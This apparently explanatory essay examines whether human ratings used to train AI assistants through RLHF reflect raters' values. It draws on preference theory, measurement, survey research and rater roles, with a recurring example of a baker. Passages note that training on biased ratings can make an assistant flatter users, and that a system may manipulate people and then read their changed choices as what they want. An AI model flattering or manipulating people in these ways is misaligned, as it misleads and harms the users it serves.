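# Do people's ratings of AI answers reflect what they value?

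## How ratings of AI answers become a quality score

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, ask people to judge their models' answers. Some raters are paid workers who follow written instructions, and others are users who click a thumbs-up or pick one of two answers during a conversation. The companies combine these judgements into a quality score, a single number for one answer or for a whole model, and use it to train new models and to decide which model is better. The best-known way to train on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model to produce answers they predict people will prefer.

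Developers often describe RLHF as a way of aligning AI with human values, but a rater records only that one person picked one text over another on one occasion. A person's underlying values are what they care about apart from this particular question and answer, though there are competing accounts of such values. Whether the choice reflects them depends partly on the person and partly on what developers do with the choice afterwards.

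### From a click to a trained model

Suppose a user writes, "My brother has asked to borrow money again. How do I tell him no?" and the model produces two answers. Answer A is several paragraphs long, opens by telling the user that their worry reflects well on them, and offers three ways to word a refusal. Answer B is two sentences long and offers one blunt refusal. A rater reads both and judges them.

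What raters can express depends on the interface. A rating scores one answer on its own, such as 4 out of 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and says which is better, and in a ranking, the rater puts several answers in order. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some comparison interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters who found two answers equally good still had to favor one.

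If the rater marks A as slightly better than B, developers usually discard the "slightly". Lambert notes that they kept only a binary label for training, with A chosen and B rejected, even when the rating was on the eight-point scale. A rater who thought A was far better would have produced the same record. The record also doesn't show that A is a good answer, because the rater only compared it with B and both may be wrong.

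Developers ask raters to compare answers because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one, and because many requests (a poem, a tactful refusal) have no correct answer to check against. Developers also give paid raters detailed guidance on what to prioritise. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote pages of instructions on how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) ask whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values. A rater who likes blunt advice may choose the gentler answer because the guidance favours it, and the label would not show why.

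Once developers have collected many such records, they train a reward model. This is typically a language model with its final layer modified so that, given a prompt and an answer, it outputs one number predicting how highly people would rate the answer. The language model being trained then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. No person reads most of these answers. If raters tended to choose long replies that open with a compliment, the reward model will probably score such replies highly, and the assistant will produce more of them, even for people who never rated anything. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the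 model before training.

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside some human judgements and counting how often the model predicts them. Lambert and colleagues put this agreement at roughly 60 to 75% in work published up to 2023, where guessing would give 50%. This could be due to a weak model, inconsistent raters, or raters who want different things, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. Even 100% agreement would show only that the model predicts which answers raters click on, not that those clicks reflect what they value.

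### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the reward model gives the long answer about the brother 1.4 and the blunt one 0.4, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it. A score of 1.4 therefore has meaning only when compared with another answer's score.

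In training, developers know the choices and have to find the scores. For each recorded choice they compute a penalty, log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is large when the current scores made that choice improbable. If A scores 1 point higher than B, choosing A adds a penalty of 0.31 and choosing B adds 1.31. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty across all the records, so a surprising choice shifts the scores more than an expected one.

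A reward model can predict a 73% split even if nobody has observed one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that developers compare only a limited number of answers, each with few others. The model therefore has to generalise from single choices about many different pairs. They trace the formula to matching players in games, where the same competitors meet repeatedly, and say it was unclear why it should also suit converting text comparisons into rewards. They partly justify this use by proving how fast the estimated scores converge when a neural network produces them. The proof is reassuring about the statistics, but it doesn't show whether raters choose in the way the formula requires.

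A rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly if each answer has a fixed worth to the rater, a random error is added to each worth on each occasion, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total, provided the errors are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Economists call this a random utility model. A rater who fits it may sometimes contradict themselves by accident, but they can't consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Their errors also don't depend on which answer came first on the screen or how the question was worded. Developers usually fit a single set of scores to many people's choices, which assumes that each answer has the same fixed worth to all of them.

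This reading is sensible for some inconsistent choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the case of a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. That is a weak preference (a gap of about 1.1 in the formula), and they accept that training on it can be defensible. But they object that random-utility models do not distinguish this case from two others that can produce the same percentages. In one, the rater has no preference and answers only because the task demands it. In the other, the choice varies systematically with something the model should not learn, such as the order in which the answers are presented.

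### Three assumptions and where they came from

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind turning ratings into a quality score: that the rater has a preference about the answer, that the task captures that preference, and that combining judgements recovers the true signal when raters disagree. AI researchers have mostly disputed the third, because raters may disagree due to real differences in values rather than error. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first two should be examined first, since there is little point in arguing over how to combine preferences that raters may not have.

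They accept that the chain works tolerably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface does not distort the answer. Many tasks with one clearly better answer plausibly meet those conditions. Their doubts concern judgements of political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support or controversial advice. The question about the brother seems closer to these judgements than to a choice between a right and a wrong sum.

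Lambert and colleagues trace these assumptions to several disciplines older than computer science. They begin with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French handbook of reasoning from 1662, which advised weighing how good or bad an outcome is together with how probable it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be placed on one scale, and Frank Ramsey made the idea quantitative in *Truth and Probability* (1931). By then, the belief that people have preferences had grown to include the belief that those preferences can be measured.

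John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this belief its most influential form in 1947, when they proved that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, a single numerical function can represent them, and the person chooses as if maximising its expected value. The person must be able to compare any two options and must not have circular preferences. When the options are gambles, small changes in the odds must not cause jumps in preference, and mixing the same third prospect into two options must not reverse their order. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says RLHF relies on this result to justify a single score. He argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, may be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions.

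A reward model only has to be approximately right, and the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for a good deal of inconsistency in single choices. But drift and framing do more damage than ordinary inconsistency because they may not average out. If a screen layout makes every rater lean towards the longer answer, collecting ten times as many choices will only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

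The second assumption, that the task captures the preference, resembles the economic doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. The economist Amartya Sen argued against it in 1973, saying that choosing something is different from preferring it. In 1984 another economist, Albert Hirschman, pointed out that people also have preferences about their own preferences. A rater might choose answer A because they enjoy the compliment at its start, but wish that compliments didn't sway them. Their click records the preference for A but not the wish. As for combining raters' preferences, Kenneth Arrow had proved by 1950 that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness.

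Psychology contributed the word "reward", from experiments on how animals learn to repeat behaviour that brings good results, and control engineering contributed much of the mathematics for maximising it. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible knows what the target is and can recognise success. Lambert and colleagues object that RLHF applies these methods to an estimate of what people prefer instead of a known target, and that a model of human preferences has no comparable best answer to find. They also distinguish claims that a discipline argued for from assumptions that practitioners took for granted, and they count the idea that pairwise choices can serve as a basis for human values among the assumptions.

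### Where human ratings remain in use in late 2026

When developers first applied RLHF to language models, people were the only reliable source of feedback. For mathematics and programming, developers can now reward a model when its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, without human feedback. For much of the rest, they use AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of a person. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, another 2026 lecture, Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent. After some early debate about whether it worked, AI feedback became the default.

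Rubrics let an AI judge score a wider range of answers. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, often written for a single prompt. For the question about the brother, one criterion might be whether the answer contains a refusal the user could say aloud. In its summary of a later chapter of Lambert's textbook, the publisher Manning credits rubrics with meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality, and adds that people still set the objectives and create the benchmarks.

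AI companies still use human judgements in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. It also states that the company may train on a conversation when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons, which is not quite the same as training on the rating itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users and human trainers among the training data, a broader category than ratings. None of these documents gives the proportion of human to AI judgements.

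Human ratings are well suited to judging tone and style, because no test can settle whether a reply is kind or clear. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a summary of another chapter of the textbook, describes RLHF in practice as focused on style and performance, which are more tractable than the full complexity of human values. It treats personalisation, or fitting a model to an individual user's preferences, as ongoing research.

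Public leaderboards rely on human choices more directly. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors compare answers from two models and pick a winner or declare a tie, and the site uses the results to rank the models. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison testing to companies.

The mix of human and AI data used in training varies with the kind of data. Lambert finds that AI-written material has largely replaced human writing for teaching models to follow instructions. For preference data, academic studies find AI judgements comparable to human ones on many tasks, but leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the others to AI. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the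 early debates, that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are less noisy but more biased. The rule is useful to an engineer, but "little bias" here can only mean little bias as a measure of what people choose, so the rule relies on the assumption that what people choose is the right thing to measure.

AI judges have known faults, including inconsistency and a tendency to favour text they generated themselves, so developers still need human judgements to check them against. Lambert lists evaluation among the areas where AI has made scoring cheap without removing the need for human judgements. A company may train a model on AI judgements alone and still rely on the choices of a few hundred human raters when it decides whether to trust the AI judge.

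## What it would mean for a rating to reflect someone's values

Suppose a woman who wants to open a bakery asks an AI assistant for feedback on her business plan and gets two answers. A flattering one praises her concept, calls the plan ready for investors and suggests a more memorable name. A blunt one warns that rent would take 40% of her projected sales and advises her not to sign the lease. She reads both and picks the flattering one. Whether that choice reflects her values depends on what we count as her values, and there are at least four possibilities.

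### Four candidates for underlying values

On the simplest account, a rating reflects someone's values if it matches a stable disposition to choose. If the baker would pick the flattering answer on most days and in most layouts, then she prefers it in this sense, and her rating is accurate. Researchers can observe dispositions, and reward models are trained to predict them. But on this account, no one can be consistently wrong about what she wants. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can also mean liking something more, or judging it better all things considered. The baker might enjoy the flattering answer more but judge the blunt one better, and researchers couldn't tell from her click which she meant.

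Her values might instead be what she would want if she were informed and had time to reflect. Philosophers call views of this type idealised-desire theories. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) describes a person's preferences as ideally tracking what her desires and commitments support as a whole. On this view, the baker can be mistaken by her own standards. If she cares most about keeping her savings and doesn't know how dangerous that rent is, a better-informed version of her would probably pick the blunt answer. But if she also knew that she had abandoned two earlier projects after harsh criticism, she might deliberately choose encouragement, or ask for a gentler warning that neither answer gives.

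On a third account, the better answer is the one that leads to a better outcome for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that satisfying someone's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is not what makes her life go well. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses his view at length. For Hausman, preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, but not when people have false beliefs, act against their own interest or are biased. If the baker signs the lease and loses her savings, the blunt answer would have served her better. But the flattering answer did her more good if rents in her street then fall and the bakery thrives, even though a well-informed person would have chosen the blunt one at the time. Researchers also have to decide which outcomes to count. They can't just ask her how satisfied she is, because,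 as Infante and colleagues note, people's reports of their own happiness shift with whatever they are attending to.

The last candidate is the principles she says she holds. The baker may say in general terms that she wants honest criticism even when it hurts, and by that principle she picked the wrong answer. Principles extend to new cases more easily than single choices do, but someone has to interpret them. Tan and colleagues call honesty and helpfulness "thick" concepts, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. To decide whether an answer is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the person was trying to achieve and judge whether the answer contributed to it. The baker may also believe in kindness, and the two principles don't determine which comes first.

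So she is disposed to choose the flattering answer, even though she professes a principle that favours the blunt one. Which answer she would want if she were informed depends on how she responds to criticism, and which would serve her best depends partly on luck. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and notes that it is unclear which layer developers should treat as authoritative. Developers who train on people's choices are in effect treating the disposition as authoritative, perhaps without meaning to.

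### Reliability, validity and how to test for them

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. If the baker picks the flattering answer 19 times out of 20, her ratings are very reliable. They are a valid measure of how she tends to choose, but a consistently wrong measure of her professed commitment to honest criticism. Whether a rating is valid therefore depends on what it is meant to measure.

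Poor reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If two rounds of ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.64, neither round can correlate with the raters' underlying values at more than 0.8. But perfectly repeatable ratings could still be unrelated to those values, so making ratings more consistent does not necessarily make them more valid.

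Nobody can look up a person's underlying values and compare them with her ratings. Researchers have to use indirect tests, and five are common.

One sign that a rating reflects someone's values is stability over time. If the baker switches to the blunt answer a week later, she may have learned something during the week, in which case the change is to her credit. If nothing relevant has changed, at least one of her choices did not express a settled view. She may have had a non-attitude, which is an answer given by someone with no opinion on the question. A stable answer is only limited evidence that she values what she chose, since a weakness for compliments can be as stable as a value, and she may repeat her earlier choice because she remembers it.

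Her rating should also stay the same when the wording or layout changes in ways that make no difference to the question. It can be hard to tell which changes those are. If she picks the flattering answer when asked which she prefers and the blunt one when asked which is more useful, she may be answering two different questions correctly. Swapping the answers' positions on the screen is a cleaner test. If her choice changes, something irrelevant affected her, but we still don't know which choice to believe. Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and others asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12, while those who were first given the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it back. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12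 is too low.

Researchers can check coherence, too, by asking about related cases. If the baker wants candour about her menu, her loan application and her CV, her taste for flattery about the business plan looks out of place. Coherence alone proves little, because someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly coherent. Nor does incoherence always mean carelessness. Thoma gives the example of a person comparing three flats:

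| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because E is larger still and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a circle. She cares about size, commute and closeness to nature, and has no settled way of trading them off.

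A rating can also predict what the rater does next or how she fares. If people who rate candid feedback highly go on to seek more of it, their ratings probably reflect a real disposition. But the same bias could affect both the rating and the behavior, since someone who rates praise highly will probably come back for more praise. Predicting how raters fare is more informative if we care about well-being, but researchers first have to decide which outcomes matter and then show that the feedback caused them.

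Finally, researchers can show the baker both answers again, explain the rent problem, and ask whether she stands by her choice. Her considered judgement is the most direct evidence available of what she would want if informed. But it is still a stated judgement, and by explaining the rent problem the researcher has more or less told her what to say. Reflection can also create consistency rather than reveal it. Infante and colleagues recall that the statistician Leonard Savage chose one gamble from each of two pairs in a way that contradicted his own theory of rational decision. After redescribing the gambles as draws from a set of numbered lottery tickets, he decided in favour of the theory. He admitted that his original choices still attracted him, so it is hard to say whether he had found his real preference or replaced it.

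### Preferences constructed while answering

All five tests are easiest to interpret if people already have the relevant values before they give a rating. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that often they don't. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third thinks they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might have values and report them with some error, know their values directly, or form them while answering. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third possibility. A preference formed this way, from whatever the situation makes prominent, is called a constructed preference.

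His main evidence is a long series of experiments on gambling. In one, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people at a Las Vegas casino two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. On average, each bet is worth about 9 chips. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the riskier one 88% of the time. Of the people who had *chosen* the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

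A person with a fixed preference between the bets should reveal the same one either way. Economists found the result alarming, and two of them, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit it. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. They offered special incentives, let participants declare indifference and had economists conduct the study, but the reversals persisted.

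Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they name a price, and more on the odds when they choose. He and two colleagues tested this by replacing the cash prizes with prizes that are harder to match to a price, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In a separate study, Slovic, Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, and the other 90% came from differences between the two ways of asking.

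If the baker's preference is of this kind, she had no view about the two answers until she read them. The compliment came first and caught her attention, and she built a preference around it. If the rent warning had been more prominent, she might have built the opposite preference, and it would have been just as much hers. Asking her again more carefully would not reveal a truer preference.

The gambling experiments can't show that people construct all their preferences. The bets were unfamiliar and almost equal in average value, so small influences would be expected to change people's choices. For someone who has refused to flatter or be flattered all her life, whether to accept flattery is neither an unfamiliar question nor a close one. Slovic also reports that two teams eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and lost a lot of money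 if they were inconsistent. Perhaps the participants discovered what they wanted, or only learned to give consistent answers to avoid the losses. Either way, people who rate AI answers rarely work under such conditions.

Tan and colleagues take a middle position, which is the most plausible reading of the evidence. They accept that people construct preferences but argue that they do so from existing reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each of several standards, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. The baker might consistently judge one answer more encouraging and the other more informative, while the weight she gives to encouragement changes with her mood. Sometimes a person can't weigh the results at all, as in Tan and colleagues' example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous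 one without political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If a rating interface makes her pick one in such a case, it will record a preference she doesn't have.

Other scholars doubt that preferences exist even in this weaker sense. Lambert and colleagues cite work suggesting that "preference" may be little more than a convenient label for a mix of psychological tendencies, social norms, feelings of duty and legal constraints.

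AI assistants can shape the preferences people form. After months of praise from an assistant, the baker may come to want praise. *Constructive Alignment* argues that if developers define success as satisfying the preferences people express, they cannot tell an assistant that respects her agency from one that wins her approval by changing what she wants.

### The search for a rational self underneath

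Some economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover a person's true preferences by working out what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this preference purification. They object that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use this model never explain how the inner agent would form its preferences, and Infante and colleagues know of no psychological theory that explains it.

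They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but never lacks information, attention, intelligence or willpower. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but he cannot calculate how much pleasure is worth how much health. If he reasons it through and still ranks neither above the other, he makes no logical error by taking whichever is in front, just as Joe does. In that case, removing Joe's errors has not produced a stable preference. The baker, too, might know everything about rents and her own psychology and still have no settled view of how much encouragement is worth how much warning.

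Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell the same product and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, it is fair to assume that she wanted to pay less, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. In many AI answers, some of the content can also be ranked objectively, such as a rent figure that is either correct or incorrect, but the rest cannot.

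Defenders of purification can reply that they don't need to imagine an inner agent. If the baker regrets every time she acted on flattery, and cares a great deal about her savings, we can conclude that she *should* prefer the blunt answer. Thoma agrees that this is the better way to understand purified preferences, but she argues that it still fails when a person's desires are vague. Someone who wants a tasteful flat may have no exact standard of taste, and replacing a single ornate door handle will never turn a tasteless flat into a tasteful one. Even if rationality requires her to adopt a precise standard, it doesn't determine which one. Until she adopts one, there may be no fact about which of two borderline flats she prefers, and more data would not help. "Encouraging" and "honest" are vague in the same way. Economists can then either leave some rankings undetermined or bring in an objective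 standard of welfare, but if they bring one in, they can no longer claim to defer entirely to the person's own judgement.

### Why choices alone can't separate values from errors

Even if the baker does have definite values, they are hard to infer from her choices alone, because each choice depends on both what she values and how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

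They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, assigns a number to everything she might do, according to how much she values it. The planner, p, contains all her rationality and all her biases, and turns those values into behaviour. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy, π, so

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants R. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows π perfectly, so that further observation has nothing to add. The difficulty is that many different pairs of p and R produce the same π. Here are four explanations of the baker's choice:

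| Explanation | Value of flattering answer | Value of blunt answer | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values praise and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value |
| She always acts against her values | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value |
| She values nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks the flattering answer regardless |
| She values the warning, but praise sways her | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to the flattering answer, then picks the higher total |

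All four predict that she picks the flattering answer, but they differ on what an assistant should do for her, since the second and fourth rows imply that it should be blunt. Her behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because any such function can be paired with a planner that ignores values and produces the same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest of these explanations would not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By that measure the silly explanations are very simple, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation seems to need much more, because it has to specify how strongly praise sways the baker, on which subjects and in what circumstances. They compare this with experiments in which the last digits of people's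 social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need a great many details like these.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Suppose we reverse the sign of both values in the realistic explanation in the last row, so that the flattering answer is worth 0 and the blunt one −1, and the baker starts by reversing all signs. She again gets 0 and 1, adds 2 for the praise and picks the flattering answer. This explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer, but it implies that she values the flattering answer more.

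Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly an AI could serve someone by its regret, the difference between the best result it could have achieved for them and the result it did achieve. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they show that whatever the AI does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would give it at least half the greatest possible regret. To do better, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong.

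People constantly make such assumptions about each other. In an example from the paper, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. She would call in either case. We could tell them apart by looking inside her reasoning to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that we knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for.

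The argument about simplicity is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A realistic explanation of the baker may be very complicated, but so is her behaviour, and the shortest program that generates the behaviour might contain that explanation. The same argument might also count against using simplicity in physics, where few people consider it useless. Physicists divide events into laws and starting conditions, and one could invent equally silly divisions there, such as a law that merely lists everything that happens. The reversal of signs is harder to dismiss, although a strict enough preference for short programs might penalise even the extra minus signs.

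Tan and colleagues suggest a better assumption, which is to treat people as resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, the baker may have relied on a quick impression because checking the rent figures was tedious, and an observer should give more weight to choices she made after longer thought. Under this assumption, it is very unlikely that she always acts against her values. But the assumption is itself normative, so their proposal applies Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion rather than refuting it.

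RLHF already depends on an assumption of this kind. Tan and colleagues describe the usual model of human choice in AI research, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × the expected value of c)

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the option she values most. With two options and β set to 1, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for random errors but not for biases. If praise sways most raters, a reward model trained on their ratings will score the flattering answer higher, just as it would if they valued that answer more.

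Some people who work on AI safety take a more relaxed view. They argue that a model that learns the somewhat biased values people express will still be broadly safe, and that people will have time to work out something better. This seems reasonable for much of what assistants do. An assistant that praises business plans too warmly is a nuisance, and the baker can ask it to be stricter. The argument is weaker where errors do serious harm or are hard to notice. Training may also turn a slight bias towards praise in the ratings into a strong one in the assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system may influence people and then take their altered behaviour as evidence of what they like, as when advertisers manipulate customers into buying a product and conclude that the customers want it.

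Tan and colleagues argue that developers should align an assistant with the standards appropriate to its role rather than with people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good business adviser, for example, would mention the rent even if the client would enjoy the answer more without it. People would still have to say what a good adviser does and recognise it in particular answers, but they would be answering a different question from "which do you prefer?"

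### When a rating needs to reflect the rater's own values

People who worry about raters' underlying values often assume that developers want to know them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that raters can play three roles, only some of which call for their own values.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they used 75% agreement with the researchers on one test as a soft cut-off. A rater in this role who lets her own taste override the guidance makes an error. Designers can check these ratings against answers they have written themselves.

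Raters can also supply evidence. Some of it concerns facts, such as whether the baker's rent comes to 40% of her projected sales, and raters need knowledge to judge these. Some of it concerns what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people would find a remark offensive. A rater can help with this either by judging other people's opinions well, whatever her own are, or by giving her own opinion as one member of a representative sample. Agreement between raters is a sensible check on factual judgements but a poor one on a representative sample, whose members may disagree because the community does.

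The third role is authority. A representative group of raters decides how the system should behave, and its decisions bind the designers because of who the raters are. The raters don't have to be right about some independent fact. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position on a disputed election or decline to answer. A single rater doesn't have this authority, and a group has it only if the designers have agreed to be bound. Raters in this role have to use their own judgement, but validity matters in a slightly different way. A vote still counts if the voter changes her mind a week later, but if the result depended on which answer appeared on the left of the screen, it would be hard to argue that the group had decided anything.

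Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI's instructions asked raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or her own convictions. The resulting data may mix all three. Coyne proposes collecting separate judgements for separate qualities. For instance, designers could decide matters of style, while knowledgeable raters check medical doses. He concedes that someone must then decide how much each quality counts, which again raises the question of whose judgement should be used.

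The baker doesn't quite fit any of these roles. Nobody hired her, and the feedback was meant for her, so her own values are directly relevant to whether it was good. But if the company adds her click to its training data, her choice will help shape the feedback other people receive. The company then treats her as evidence of what users in general want, or as a voter on their behalf, although she isn't part of a representative sample and was only asked which answer she preferred.

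## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

If the baker switches to the blunt answer a week later for no good reason, her rating fails the stability test, but it is not obvious why she switched. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why people change their survey answers this way, and their explanations also apply to raters.

### Three explanations from survey research

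In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, their earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a small group seemed to have firm views and everyone else seemed to answer at random. Answers changed no more over four years than over two, which suggests that people weren't gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

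Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions caused much of the inconsistency. Someone with a settled view may interpret a vague question differently each time. Once Achen allowed for this kind of error, the underlying attitudes looked quite stable. He also found that well-informed people had nearly as much trouble with the questions as everyone else, which suggested that the problem was the questions rather than the people.

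Converse and Achen could disagree so sharply because the same numbers fit both accounts. Suppose people's answers correlate at 0.4 between any two of the three interviews. That could happen if 40% of people had permanent views and the other 60% answered at random. But in the measurement theory that Achen used,

correlation between two interviews = reliability of the question × stability of the attitude

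If attitudes had shifted, the four-year correlation would be lower than the two-year ones, because it would reflect the shifts from both two-year periods. All three correlations are 0.4, so the attitudes have a stability of 1 and the question has a reliability of 0.4. Either most people have no opinion, or everyone has a permanent opinion that the question measures badly.

John Zaller doubted that people have a single true attitude to measure. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If seven in ten of the baker's thoughts about feedback favour honesty, and she answers each time from one thought drawn at random, she will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). She can therefore change her answer without guessing, even if nothing is wrong with the question.

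Each explanation calls for a different response. If Converse is right about a rating, developers should discard it. If Achen is right, they should rewrite the question. If Zaller is right, they should ask the question several times and record how often the rater gives each answer. Raters have an easier task than Converse's respondents in one way, because they judge a concrete text rather than an abstract policy.

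### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four types of response, which partly overlap with these explanations. The examples below come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored AI answers from 1 to 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same answer.

| Type | Example | Scores | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
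| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

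They describe a scale running from responses that give no information about the rater's values to responses that give a lot. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to tell apart because both produce unstable scores. Ghafouri and colleagues separate the two by content. They could not think of any preference that would lead someone to score a simple greeting at both 10 and 100. But the reply about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive, so a rater might have real reasons for both scores and weigh those reasons differently on different days.

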